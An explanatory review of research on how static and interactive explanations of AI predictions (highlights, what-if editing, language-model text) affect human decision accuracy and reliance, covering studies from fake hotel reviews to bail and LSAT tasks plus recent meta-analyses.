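# Interactive and static explanations of AI predictions: effects on human decisions

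## What are static and interactive explanations, and how is their effect on judgement measured?

An explanation of an AI prediction is information shown alongside the prediction about why the model made it. It may highlight the words in a hotel review that weighed most heavily, or list the facts about a defendant that raised a risk score. Researchers study these explanations mainly in settings where a model advises and a person makes the final decision, such as when a judge rules on bail, a doctor makes a diagnosis, or a traveller decides whether a review is fake. The explanations are meant to help people spot bad predictions.

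People keep the final say in many of these settings for legal and ethical reasons. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) cites a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court held that a COMPAS score should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison, but that judges may consult the scores if they know the tool's limitations. A judge who consults a score therefore needs some way to tell whether it is reliable.

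A static explanation is a fixed display of why a model made a prediction, which the reader cannot question or change. An interactive explanation responds to the reader, for example by showing how the prediction changes when the reader edits the input. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compares the two to one-way and two-way conversations. The study is one of the founding experiments, from 2019 to 2021, that used simple linear classifiers and BERT, a language model from 2018. By 2026 researchers were also testing explanations written by large language models, but much of the vocabulary comes from the earlier work.

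### One case, explained two ways

A linear classifier is about the simplest kind of model that makes predictions. It takes a set of features, meaning single facts about a case, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the scores fit past outcomes as well as possible. Take an invented model that predicts whether a defendant released before trial will violate the terms of release, say by missing a court date:

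score = 1.5 × (earlier failure to appear) + 0.2 × (number of prior arrests) − 0.05 × (age in years)

The first feature is 1 if the defendant has failed to appear in court before and 0 if not. A positive score means "will violate". For a 30-year-old with two arrests and one failure to appear, the score is 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.4, so the model's answer for the case, called the predicted label, is "will violate".

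The usual static explanation of such a prediction highlights the features that matter most in colour. Unsigned highlights show only how much each feature matters. Here they would give the failure to appear and the defendant's age the same dark shade, since each moves the score by 1.5, and the reader could not tell that they move it in opposite directions. Signed highlights also show which answer each feature favours, perhaps with pink for the failure and the arrests and blue for age. Whether highlights are signed can depend on how researchers compute them. Lai and colleagues computed one set for BERT from its attention values, which are internal numbers from 0 to 1 and so do not indicate direction. They also produced signed highlights for BERT with LIME, a method that approximates a single prediction with a simple linear model and uses that model's weights.

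What-if editing shows how close the case is to the opposite prediction, which even signed highlights leave out. If the reader changes the defendant's age to 40, the score becomes 1.5 + 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.1 and the prediction flips to "will not violate". Removing one arrest leaves the score at 0.2 and doesn't change the prediction. Removing the failure to appear lowers the score to −1.1, and a 30-year-old without that failure would need eight arrests to bring it back above zero.

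A designer could print all of those results in a fixed table, but an interactive explanation lets the user pick the question. The edits show that the model treats 40-year-olds more leniently, but not whether it is right, since they don't show whether 40-year-olds actually turn up in court more often.

In Liu and colleagues' interfaces, participants used sliders to change a defendant's age and number of prior arrests, and menus to change other features. When the task was to guess a person's profession from a short online biography, they clicked on words to delete them and watched whether the predicted profession changed.

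### When the help arrives

People can get help in two phases. In the training phase, they work through examples with explanations before anyone scores their decisions. In the prediction phase, they decide new cases and researchers score the results. AI help shown during the prediction phase is called real-time assistance. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, most participants studied five or six training examples, guessing each answer before learning the true one, and then decided 20 new cases. After each training example, they took a feature quiz, which asked which feature pushed the prediction up and which pushed it down. For the invented defendant, the correct answers would be "earlier failure to appear" and "age".

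The two phases test different things, because a person who sees the predicted label while deciding can score well by copying it, but without any AI on the screen they have to rely on whatever they learned in the training phase. Such learning may also matter when people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 370 experimental conditions from 74 studies and suggests that people and AI do better together when people get both explanations and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

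### What counts as better judgement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases a person decides correctly. Accuracy gain is the accuracy of a person with AI help minus the accuracy of the AI alone on the same cases. If the person gets 12 of 20 defendants right (60%) and the AI gets 13 right (65%), the accuracy gain is −5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues used accuracy gain because each participant saw a different random set of cases, and some sets were easier for the AI than others.

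Help that produces a negative gain may still be useful, since the same person might have got only 11 right unaided. But on accuracy alone, it would be best to let the AI decide. Complementary performance is the stricter standard, and it requires a person with AI help to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies that credited explanations with improving decisions and found at most one that had probably met this standard. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, for example, people guessing strangers' income brackets were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

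*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis designed to update itself as new studies appear, found the same pattern. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For 171 effect sizes, the studies had also tested the AI alone, and people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older systems, found a shortfall of 0.23. Results vary widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

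Accuracy gain can also rise for reasons unrelated to the person, such as a drop in the model's accuracy. Models usually do worse on out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from their training data, than on in-distribution cases, which resemble it. Liu and colleagues trained one model only on defendants aged 25 or over, then tested it on both that group and younger defendants. The model was 68.4% accurate on the older group and 55.0% accurate on the younger. People working without AI were also less accurate on the younger group (55.9%, compared with 60.9% on the older), but they went from 7.5 percentage points below the model to 0.9 points above it.

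Nor does a single accuracy figure show how a person dealt with the AI's mistakes. Overreliance means accepting the AI's prediction when it is wrong (some studies call it overtrust). Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting a prediction that is right. Here are three invented people who judge the same 20 cases, 13 of which the AI gets right:

| | Accepts correct advice (of 13) | Accepts wrong advice (of 7) | Cases right (of 20) | Accuracy gain | Overreliance | Underreliance |
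|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 5 | 12 | −5 points | 71% | 23% |
| Person B | 13 | 7 | 13 | 0 points | 100% | 0% |
| Person C | 11 | 2 | 16 | +15 points | 29% | 15% |

Person B accepts every AI prediction. An explanation persuasive enough to turn A into B would raise accuracy and accuracy gain, but it would also remove the last check on the model's errors. Of the three, only C uses the predictions in the way explanations are supposed to encourage.

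Real data can show the same split. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) re-analysed the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, which had produced complementary performance on all three tasks. On questions from the US law school admission test, people alone scored 58.2%, the AI 65.0% and people with the AI 69.3%. But on all 23 items the AI got wrong across the three tasks, people with AI help did worse than people without it. The re-analysis also calculated a ceiling, which is the accuracy people would reach if they took the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise did as well as they do alone. For the law school questions the ceiling is 85.5%, and people with AI help closed only 21% of the gap between the AI's score and this ceiling. On the other two tasks they closed 38% and 36% of the gap, so people missed most of the possible gain on all three tasks despite achieving complementary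 performance.

For this reason, some recent experiments report results for correct and wrong AI predictions separately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each group of puzzle-solvers that received AI advice saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones. The study scored agreement with the correct predictions separately from recovery from the wrong ones. This practice is common but not universal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance.

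Someone who agrees with wrong AI advice counts as overreliant even if they would have made the same mistake without it. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask participants for an answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Researchers can then count how often participants switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice. Asking for an answer first makes the task somewhat artificial, since a tool in daily use would often show its advice straight away.

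*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) takes another approach, borrowed from research on perception. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text, with feedback during training but not during testing. The study measured their sensitivity, meaning how well they told texts with the theme from texts without it, separately from their criterion, meaning how readily they answered "yes". Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in their criterion, so that one detains too many people and the other releases too many.

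Studies also measure understanding of the model and perceived usefulness, which concern the explanation more than the decision. Understanding the model means being able to work out what it does, for example whether its prediction would change if the defendant were 40. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four conditions: no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, point counterfactuals (in the invented case, "at 40 the prediction would change") and interval counterfactuals ("at 38 or older it would change"). Only interval counterfactuals did better than no explanation, both on understanding and on trust as shown in behaviour. Perceived usefulness is how useful people say an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) had people check factual claims with an AI system that was sometimes wrong, and asked them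 after each decision to rate the explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7.

There is no strong reason to expect an explanation that improves one of these measures to improve the others. Someone can memorize the invented model's three weights and still not know whether the 30-year-old will come to court. People may rate an explanation highly because it makes a decision feel easier, even if the decision is wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can also report great trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn of such problems in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. A proxy task is a stand-in for the real decision, such as guessing what the model will predict. Bansal and colleagues cite that work as their reason for measuring the accuracy of final decisions directly.

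### Where the right answers come from

The effect an explanation can have also depends on the task. Lai and colleagues distinguish two modes. In the emulating mode, people supply the correct answers and the model learns to reproduce their judgement, as when crowd workers label the objects in photographs. In the discovering mode, the answers come from events, such as whether a defendant appeared in court or whether the author of a hotel review had stayed at the hotel. A model can then pick up patterns that people overlook or find counterintuitive.

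*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that crowd workers had made up. A linear classifier told them apart with 86.3% accuracy, while people without help do little better than chance. One sign of a fake review was the word "Chicago", which gave the paper its title. People who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. A reader who sees only the coloured word is unlikely to guess why it matters.

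Explanations are easier to check on tasks where people need less help. When a model emulates people, they can check an explanation against their own knowledge. If it marks "great" as a sign of praise in the phrase "not great", anyone can see the error. Lai and colleagues think explanations for such tasks serve mainly to debug the model. When a model discovers patterns people don't know, they need more help but have much less to check the explanation against. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, one participant saw that a violent offence counted towards "will not violate" and thought it should be the other way round. The researchers guessed that people facing grave charges behave more carefully because more is at stake. Whether to override the model depends on whether some such reason is real, which can't be determined from highlights.

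Lai and colleagues note that the two modes are ends of a continuum, since a novice may still learn something from a model that copies experts. The distinction also affects how widely results apply. Liu and colleagues argue that where people define the right answer, human accuracy is 100% by definition, and "improvement" mostly means bringing one person into line with the majority. They place judging whether a review is positive or negative near that end of the continuum. Two of the three tasks used by Bansal and colleagues were of this kind, so complementary performance on them is weak evidence that it will appear in bail decisions.

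### The argument from psychology for interactive explanations

When Liu and colleagues designed their study, experiments on AI-assisted decisions had mostly used static explanations. The case for interactive ones came largely from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. Miller relies on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that explanation is a form of conversation in which one person tries to close a gap in what another knows. In this view, a good explainer first works out why an event happened, then conveys the explanation to the listener, keeping to what is relevant to the listener's question.

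Two findings in Miller's review count against fixed displays in particular. The first is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A defence lawyer might ask why the model predicts a violation for this client but not the previous one, or this year but not last year. Those questions need different answers, and the designer of a static explanation has to choose one in advance. The second finding concerns relevance. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, participants explained why a student had assaulted someone after a school fight, and they picked different causes depending on what they believed the listener already knew. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that irrelevant details about a student made people's forecasts of the student's grades less extreme, as if those details had diluted the useful facts.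 A display that colours every feature may dilute the useful ones in a similar way.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) takes a similar position, recommending that designers always treat explanation as an interactive process, with repetition where needed to clear up confusion. The interaction doesn't have to be spoken. Miller notes that a person could ask a question by manipulating an object on a screen and get a visual answer. Dragging the age slider from 30 to 40 is one way to ask such a question.

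Liu and colleagues also cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo for the view that explanations arise from interaction. The citation is a stretch, because Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*, expressly sets communication aside and reviews how explaining affects a person's own reasoning. It supports interactive designs only indirectly. People who explain new material to themselves learn more than people who read it twice or only receive feedback, and the benefit is greatest on unfamiliar problems. In one experiment, by Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman, young children worked through 24 problems about other people's false beliefs. Children who had to explain every correct answer went on to solve a new type of problem, while those who explained only half of them did not, though they also had fewer sessions. Learners therefore seem to benefit from doing the explaining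 themselves. A slider does not ensure that they do, because a person can drag it back and forth without forming any idea of why the prediction changes. Lombrozo adds that explanations built on false beliefs can perpetuate errors.

Miller's argument also has a gap, because its evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. A human explainer keeps track of what the listener knows and notices when the listener is lost, but with a what-if display, users must think of good questions themselves. One participant in Liu and colleagues' pilot study, when faced with the controls, said "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In the main experiments, people's decisions were no more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones, although people judging defendants were more likely to call the interactive help useful.

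## How much do highlights and predicted labels help while a person decides?

When AI helps a person decide, most of the improvement comes from the predicted label. Explanations shown next to the label usually add little, and when they do add something, it is often because people accept the model's answer more readily. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an early experiment that separated the effect of the label from that of the explanations.

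### From no help to the model's answer

Lai and Tan used the Chicago hotel reviews that Lai and colleagues also used later, with a linear classifier that judged 87% of the test reviews correctly. Crowd workers saw three training examples, then decided whether each of 20 new reviews was genuine or fake, with a small bonus for every correct answer. Lai and Tan placed the possible kinds of help on a spectrum from people deciding alone to the machine deciding without them. Explanations that don't reveal the model's answer are near the human end, followed by the predicted label, and then the label with a statement that the model is about 87% accurate. Lai and Tan wanted to find out how little they could show people from the model and still help them, because a person who just follows the label has in effect handed over the decision.

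The explanations without labels came in three versions. Two highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, either all in one colour or in graded shades of blue. The third showed two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake. Lai and Tan did not use colour to show whether a word counted towards genuine or fake, because that would have hinted at the predicted label. People without any help were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Both kinds of highlights improved accuracy slightly but significantly, and the similar reviews did not.

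Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might not have produced even this small improvement without the three training examples. One example was a fake review in which the word "my" was highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same thing in the new reviews: "I tried to match the pattern from the example."

Accuracy rose much further once people saw the label:

| Help shown with each review | Accuracy |
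|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and unsigned highlights | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Adding highlights to the label raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, almost as much as telling people how good the model was, but mostly by making people follow the model more often. Participants who saw the label and the highlights chose the model's answer in 78.7% of cases and were right in 72.5%, which implies that they accepted about 79% of the correct labels and about 74% of the wrong ones. Accepting 78.7% of the labels at random would have given an accuracy of 71.2%.

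Lai and Tan also tried highlighting words at random. People who saw a predicted label with random highlights accepted it 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw the label alone. The real highlights did better than the random ones, so the choice of words mattered, but part of the effect came from simply seeing highlights.

Statements of accuracy had a similar effect even when they gave people no reason to trust the model. Some participants read that the model was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. They still did significantly better, and accepted more labels, than people who saw no statement. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", which suggests that many people hadn't understood the percentage.

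### Six levels of help after the same tutorial

Lai and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with more preparation. In the second experiment of *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, 480 people first went through the same tutorial, which combined written guidelines for spotting fake reviews with ten worked examples. They then judged 20 reviews with one of six levels of real-time assistance, with 80 people at each level:

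- no help
- unsigned highlights
- signed highlights, with green for words that suggest a genuine review and red for words that suggest a fake one
- signed highlights and the predicted label
- signed highlights, the label and the option of looking at the guidelines again
- all of the above and a statement that the model is about 86% accurate

Unsigned highlights did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.67). Signed highlights raised it from about 60% to about 70% (p < 0.001). Adding the predicted label, the guidelines or the accuracy statement brought no significant further gain, although the group that got everything had the highest accuracy. The model scored 86.3%.

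People did about as well with signed highlights as with the predicted label. Lai and colleagues see this as a point in favour of signed highlights, because they think highlights push people less strongly towards the model's answer and leave more of the decision to the person. Before the experiment, they had registered a prediction that people would do better with the label than with highlights alone.

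### Why signed highlights nearly give the answer away

A less flattering reading is that signed highlights let people work out the model's label. A linear model's label depends only on whether its score is positive or negative, and signed highlights show the largest terms of that score, with colour for the sign and darkness for the size. A reader who weighs up the two colours is therefore estimating the score. For the invented defendant with the failure to appear, the pink features add 1.9 to the score and the blue one subtracts 1.5, so a reader who knows nothing about courts can see more pink than blue and infer that the model predicts "will violate".

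Counting the red and green words also works on real reviews. One example from the tutorials had seven red words ("ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will") and three green ones ("on", "that" and "very"). Anyone who counts them will call the review fake, as the model correctly did. Counting should give the predicted label on most reviews, but it can fail because the display shows only ten words and because one dark word can outweigh several pale ones.

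This reading fits the results well. Unsigned highlights can't be added up in this way, and they didn't help. The label gave people little information beyond the signed highlights, and adding it made no significant difference. People could therefore gain ten points by reading off the model's answer, without understanding why "chicago" should count against a review. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from this, because no group saw the label without highlights.

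However, participants can't have counted colours consistently, or their accuracy would have been much closer to the model's 86.3%. They also accepted correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones, which could be a sign of judgement or a by-product of the colours. A model's errors often come from mixed evidence, and a reader who sees about as much red as green may hesitate without having noticed any error.

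Lai and colleagues were also encouraged that 26 of the 320 people (8.1%) whose help included signed highlights beat the model on their own 20 reviews. In an earlier experiment without real-time assistance, only 2 of 480 had done so. But with only 20 reviews each, people can beat the model by luck. Someone who is right 70% of the time would beat a model that is right 86.3% of the time in about 7% of such sets, if their errors are independent. The figure would be lower if the highlights led people into some of the model's own mistakes. Luck could therefore explain a large part of the 8.1%, which is weak evidence that some participants had learned to correct the model.

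### Explanations written by language models

Highlights from a linear classifier are poor explanations. Whether fluent text from a modern language model does better has so far depended heavily on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found opposite results for two kinds of problem.

The visual problems were RAVEN matrices, which are grids of shapes with one panel missing. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could change their answer each time. They were right 37.0% of the time at first, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer, but it rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

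A second study gave 100 people harder puzzles of the same type, with advice that was right 60% of the time. People working alone got 24.6% right. Of the four groups with AI help, one saw only the predicted answer, and the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for each option. These four groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences between them were not significant, so practically the whole gain on these puzzles came from the prediction.

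The other problems were logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and here the explanation made the difference. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Eighty people took part, 20 in each group:

| Help shown with each LSAT question | Accuracy | Accepted correct predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
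| Prediction and explanation by human experts | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people were right 72.5% of the time, 24 percentage points more than with the prediction alone and 12.5 points more than the AI itself. They accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than persuade people to agree with the AI. People still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Nobody answered these questions unaided, so the study did not measure how much the prediction alone helped.

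A likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and see where it goes wrong. A written description of how shapes change across a grid is harder to check against the picture. On the RAVEN puzzles, people with written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups fell just short of significance. The LSAT result is the most encouraging one for static explanations in the recent literature, but it needs repeating because each group had only 20 people, who answered ten questions each.

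### More acceptance or better judgement?

Larger studies have mostly found the pattern that the hotel reviews suggested. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone got advice from GPT-5.1, a language model that had examined each car's photographs and technical data. The advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only this advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the data alone, or both the explanation and the verdicts.

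Accuracy rose with each addition, from 61.8% with the advice alone to 66.9% with all the additions. The explanations had a small but significant effect of their own. When the advice was right, people accepted it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. The explanations did not measurably help people spot wrong advice, which they overrode 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without.

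Comparing the groups given the least and the most information shows how accuracy can still rise. People given the most information accepted 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8%, but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Because three quarters of the advice was right, these changes raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If only half the advice had been right, the same changes would have raised it by 0.6 points. Any display that persuades people to follow the AI will therefore look better in an experiment when the AI is more accurate. This probably also explains part of the large effect in Lai and Tan's study, where the model was right 87% of the time and people on their own were guessing.

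Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation and followed the advice more often. Disagreement didn't change their decisions. No group reached the 75% accuracy it would have achieved by always accepting the advice.

### Highlights compared with text

Written explanations seem more persuasive than highlights, which has both benefits and drawbacks. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise had to refer to the student's effort and to something specific, so "good job" didn't qualify. The AI was GPT-4, and the researchers picked cases on which it was right 80% of the time. Each participant judged 20 cases in each of five conditions: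 no AI, the predicted label alone, the label with highlights, the label with written reasoning, and the label with both. The highlights marked the passages that GPT-4 classified as meeting the standard for effective praise.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Tutors and panel members averaged between 70% and 77% in every condition, with or without AI, which was below the AI's own accuracy. People took ten to thirteen seconds per case with either kind of explanation, compared with six to seven with the label alone.

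Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlights had no significant effect. Among tutors, for example, overreliance rose from 66% with the label alone to 75% with reasoning added. These rates are high, but Chen and colleagues found that people working without any AI also got more than half of the same cases wrong, and each condition included only four cases on which the AI was wrong. The increase from written reasoning is harder to dismiss because it comes from comparing the same people with and without the text.

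Text from a language model helped people catch errors on the LSAT but made them more gullible when judging whether praise was effective. The text is harder to check in the praise task, because the right answer is partly a matter of opinion and a fluent argument for the wrong one may be hard to refute.

People also can't benefit from explanations they don't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. After making a first choice, participants saw the AI's suggestion, either alone or with the importance of each feature shown as signed highlights, a bar chart or text. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to pick the wrong answer to prove they were paying attention. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the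 instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

That hidden test was harsh because it came with the easiest case of the set, where everyone's first choice already matched the AI's suggestion, and people generally spent little time on suggestions they agreed with. Accuracy across the 283 participants still rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. Surprisingly, final answers given within two seconds were right more often (75.1%) than those that took more than twenty seconds (66.8%). Harder cases probably take longer, so this doesn't show that reading the explanations does harm. But Spillner and colleagues had designed the study on the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, and other researchers may well be assuming the same.

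Fake reviews are again a test case, now that language models can write both the reviews and the explanations. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is real. The interviewees mentioned cues such as first-hand detail, a coherent story and plausible emotion. The researchers then had a language model explain a classifier's verdicts in those terms, and compared these narratives with ordinary word highlights. The 166 people who rated both found the narratives easier to understand, more satisfying, more trustworthy and more helpful for deciding.

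These are ratings, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone judged reviews more accurately. Unaided people in Lai and Tan's experiment did no better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so the cues they believe in are not a reliable guide. A narrative built around those cues will sound right to readers whether or not the cues influenced the model's prediction. Naveed and colleagues also found the narratives more persuasive, but given the tutoring study, that is as much a reason for concern as a benefit.

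### What the meta-analyses found

Results vary widely between experiments, so averages are useful. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All measured accuracy on classification tasks and showed the explanation while people were deciding. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, and by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation of accuracy between participants was 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, AI advice with an explanation would improve accuracy by about six percentage points, about one of which would come from the explanation.

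Even that one point is doubtful. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, checking, for instance, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly and reported all their results. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. Explanations based on the importance of features, which include highlights, had an effect of 0.11, example cases 0.07, and counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would flip the prediction, −0.02. The differences between the three types were not significant, so these results give a designer little basis for choosing one.

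Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger and more varied set of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But when choosing between fixed options, they did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither showing the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference, and the authors suggest that researchers should spend less effort on both.

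Whether people or the AI performed better alone did matter. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73% on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, highlights are least likely to work on tasks like the hotel reviews, where people most need help.

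Explanations can work well in some cases even when their average effect is close to zero, and the LSAT study may be one of those cases. Most studies in these meta-analyses tested older explanation methods, so they provide little evidence about text from recent language models. Still, the meta-analyses make it hard to argue that adding a static explanation is a safe default for improving decisions.

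It may even be better not to show people the AI's advice before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed several datasets, including Lai and Tan's, to test a scheme that collects the person's and the AI's judgements independently and breaks the tie when they disagree. The scheme was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. In a dataset with expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not help, while the independent scheme raised accuracy by three percentage points.

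## Can a training phase teach people what the model has learned?

Explanations shown during a decision add little on average, so researchers have also tried training people beforehand. Some training teaches the patterns a model has found, so that people can do the task better themselves. Tutorials like this have made people slightly better at spotting fake hotel reviews, but still far less accurate than the model. Other training shows people where the AI tends to go wrong, so that they know when to rely on it. This raised accuracy in an experiment with road images but made no difference in one with exam questions.

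### Guidelines and worked examples

Lai and colleagues suspected that highlights had helped so little in earlier experiments because people saw them without preparation. They designed two kinds of tutorial about the Chicago hotel reviews, both based on what machine learning models had learned from such reviews.

The first kind was a list of six written guidelines, paraphrased from scientific papers. According to the list, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. They are more emotional and contain more verbs, superlatives such as "cleanest", and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews use more concrete language, especially about space, with words like "small", "bathroom" and "location". Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list.

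The second kind consisted of ten reviews from the model's training data. Participants first decided whether each review was genuine or fake. They then saw the correct answer, the model's prediction and the review with its ten most important words in green or red. They could move on after ten seconds. The linear model happened to be right about all the example reviews.

### Choosing the ten examples

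Ten reviews contain only a small part of the vocabulary the model uses, so the choice of reviews to show people might matter. Lai and colleagues compared random selection with two other methods of choosing examples.

The first method, SP-LIME, comes from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who also developed LIME. It looks for a set of reviews that covers as many important features as possible. W_ij stands for the weight of feature j in review i, ignoring its sign. In the tutorials, this weight counted as zero unless the feature was one of the ten highlighted words. The overall importance of feature j across all n reviews is

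I_j = √(W_1j + W_2j + … + W_nj)

Because of the square root, a word that has the same weight in four times as many reviews is only twice as important. This reduces the advantage that common words have over rarer ones.

The score of a set of reviews is the total importance of all features that occur in at least one of them. A feature that occurs twice counts only once. Suppose a designer has three reviews with the invented weights below and wants to pick two:

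| | Feature a | Feature b | Feature c | Feature d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| R3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | √9 = 3 | √4 = 2 | √9 = 3 | √1 = 1 |

SP-LIME chooses reviews greedily, adding the one that raises the score most at each step. R1 covers features a and b, for a score of 5. R2 covers a and c, for 6, and R3 covers b and d, for 3. SP-LIME therefore picks R2 first. R1 would now add only 2, since R2 already covers a, while R3 would add 3. SP-LIME picks R3 second, although it had the lowest score on its own, and the two reviews together cover all four features.

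A greedy choice may not be the best one, but its score here is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a review can only lose value as other reviews cover its features.

SP-LIME doesn't reward repetition, but people remember things better when they see them again after a gap. Lai and colleagues therefore devised a second method based on spaced repetition. It counts a feature's importance only if the feature recurs at least three positions later in the tutorial. Feature a would count if R2 came first and R1 fourth, because it occurs in both, but not if R1 came third. The score now depends on the order of the examples. It also no longer has diminishing returns, because a feature's first occurrence adds nothing and a later one adds its full importance. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this method.

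### How much people learned

Experiment 1 tested whether people could use what they had learned in training without AI on the screen. It had 480 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in six groups of 80. One group had no training. The other five trained with the guidelines, random examples, SP-LIME examples, spaced-repetition examples, or the guidelines combined with spaced-repetition examples. All participants then judged 20 new reviews and earned five cents for each correct answer.

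The trained groups were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the model. All did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007). For the combined tutorial, the p-value was 0.10. No tutorial was significantly better than another.

Lai and colleagues had registered predictions that examples would beat guidelines, that selected examples would beat random ones, that spaced repetition would beat SP-LIME, and that the combined tutorial would do best. The results supported none of these, and only partly supported a fifth prediction, that any training would be better than none.

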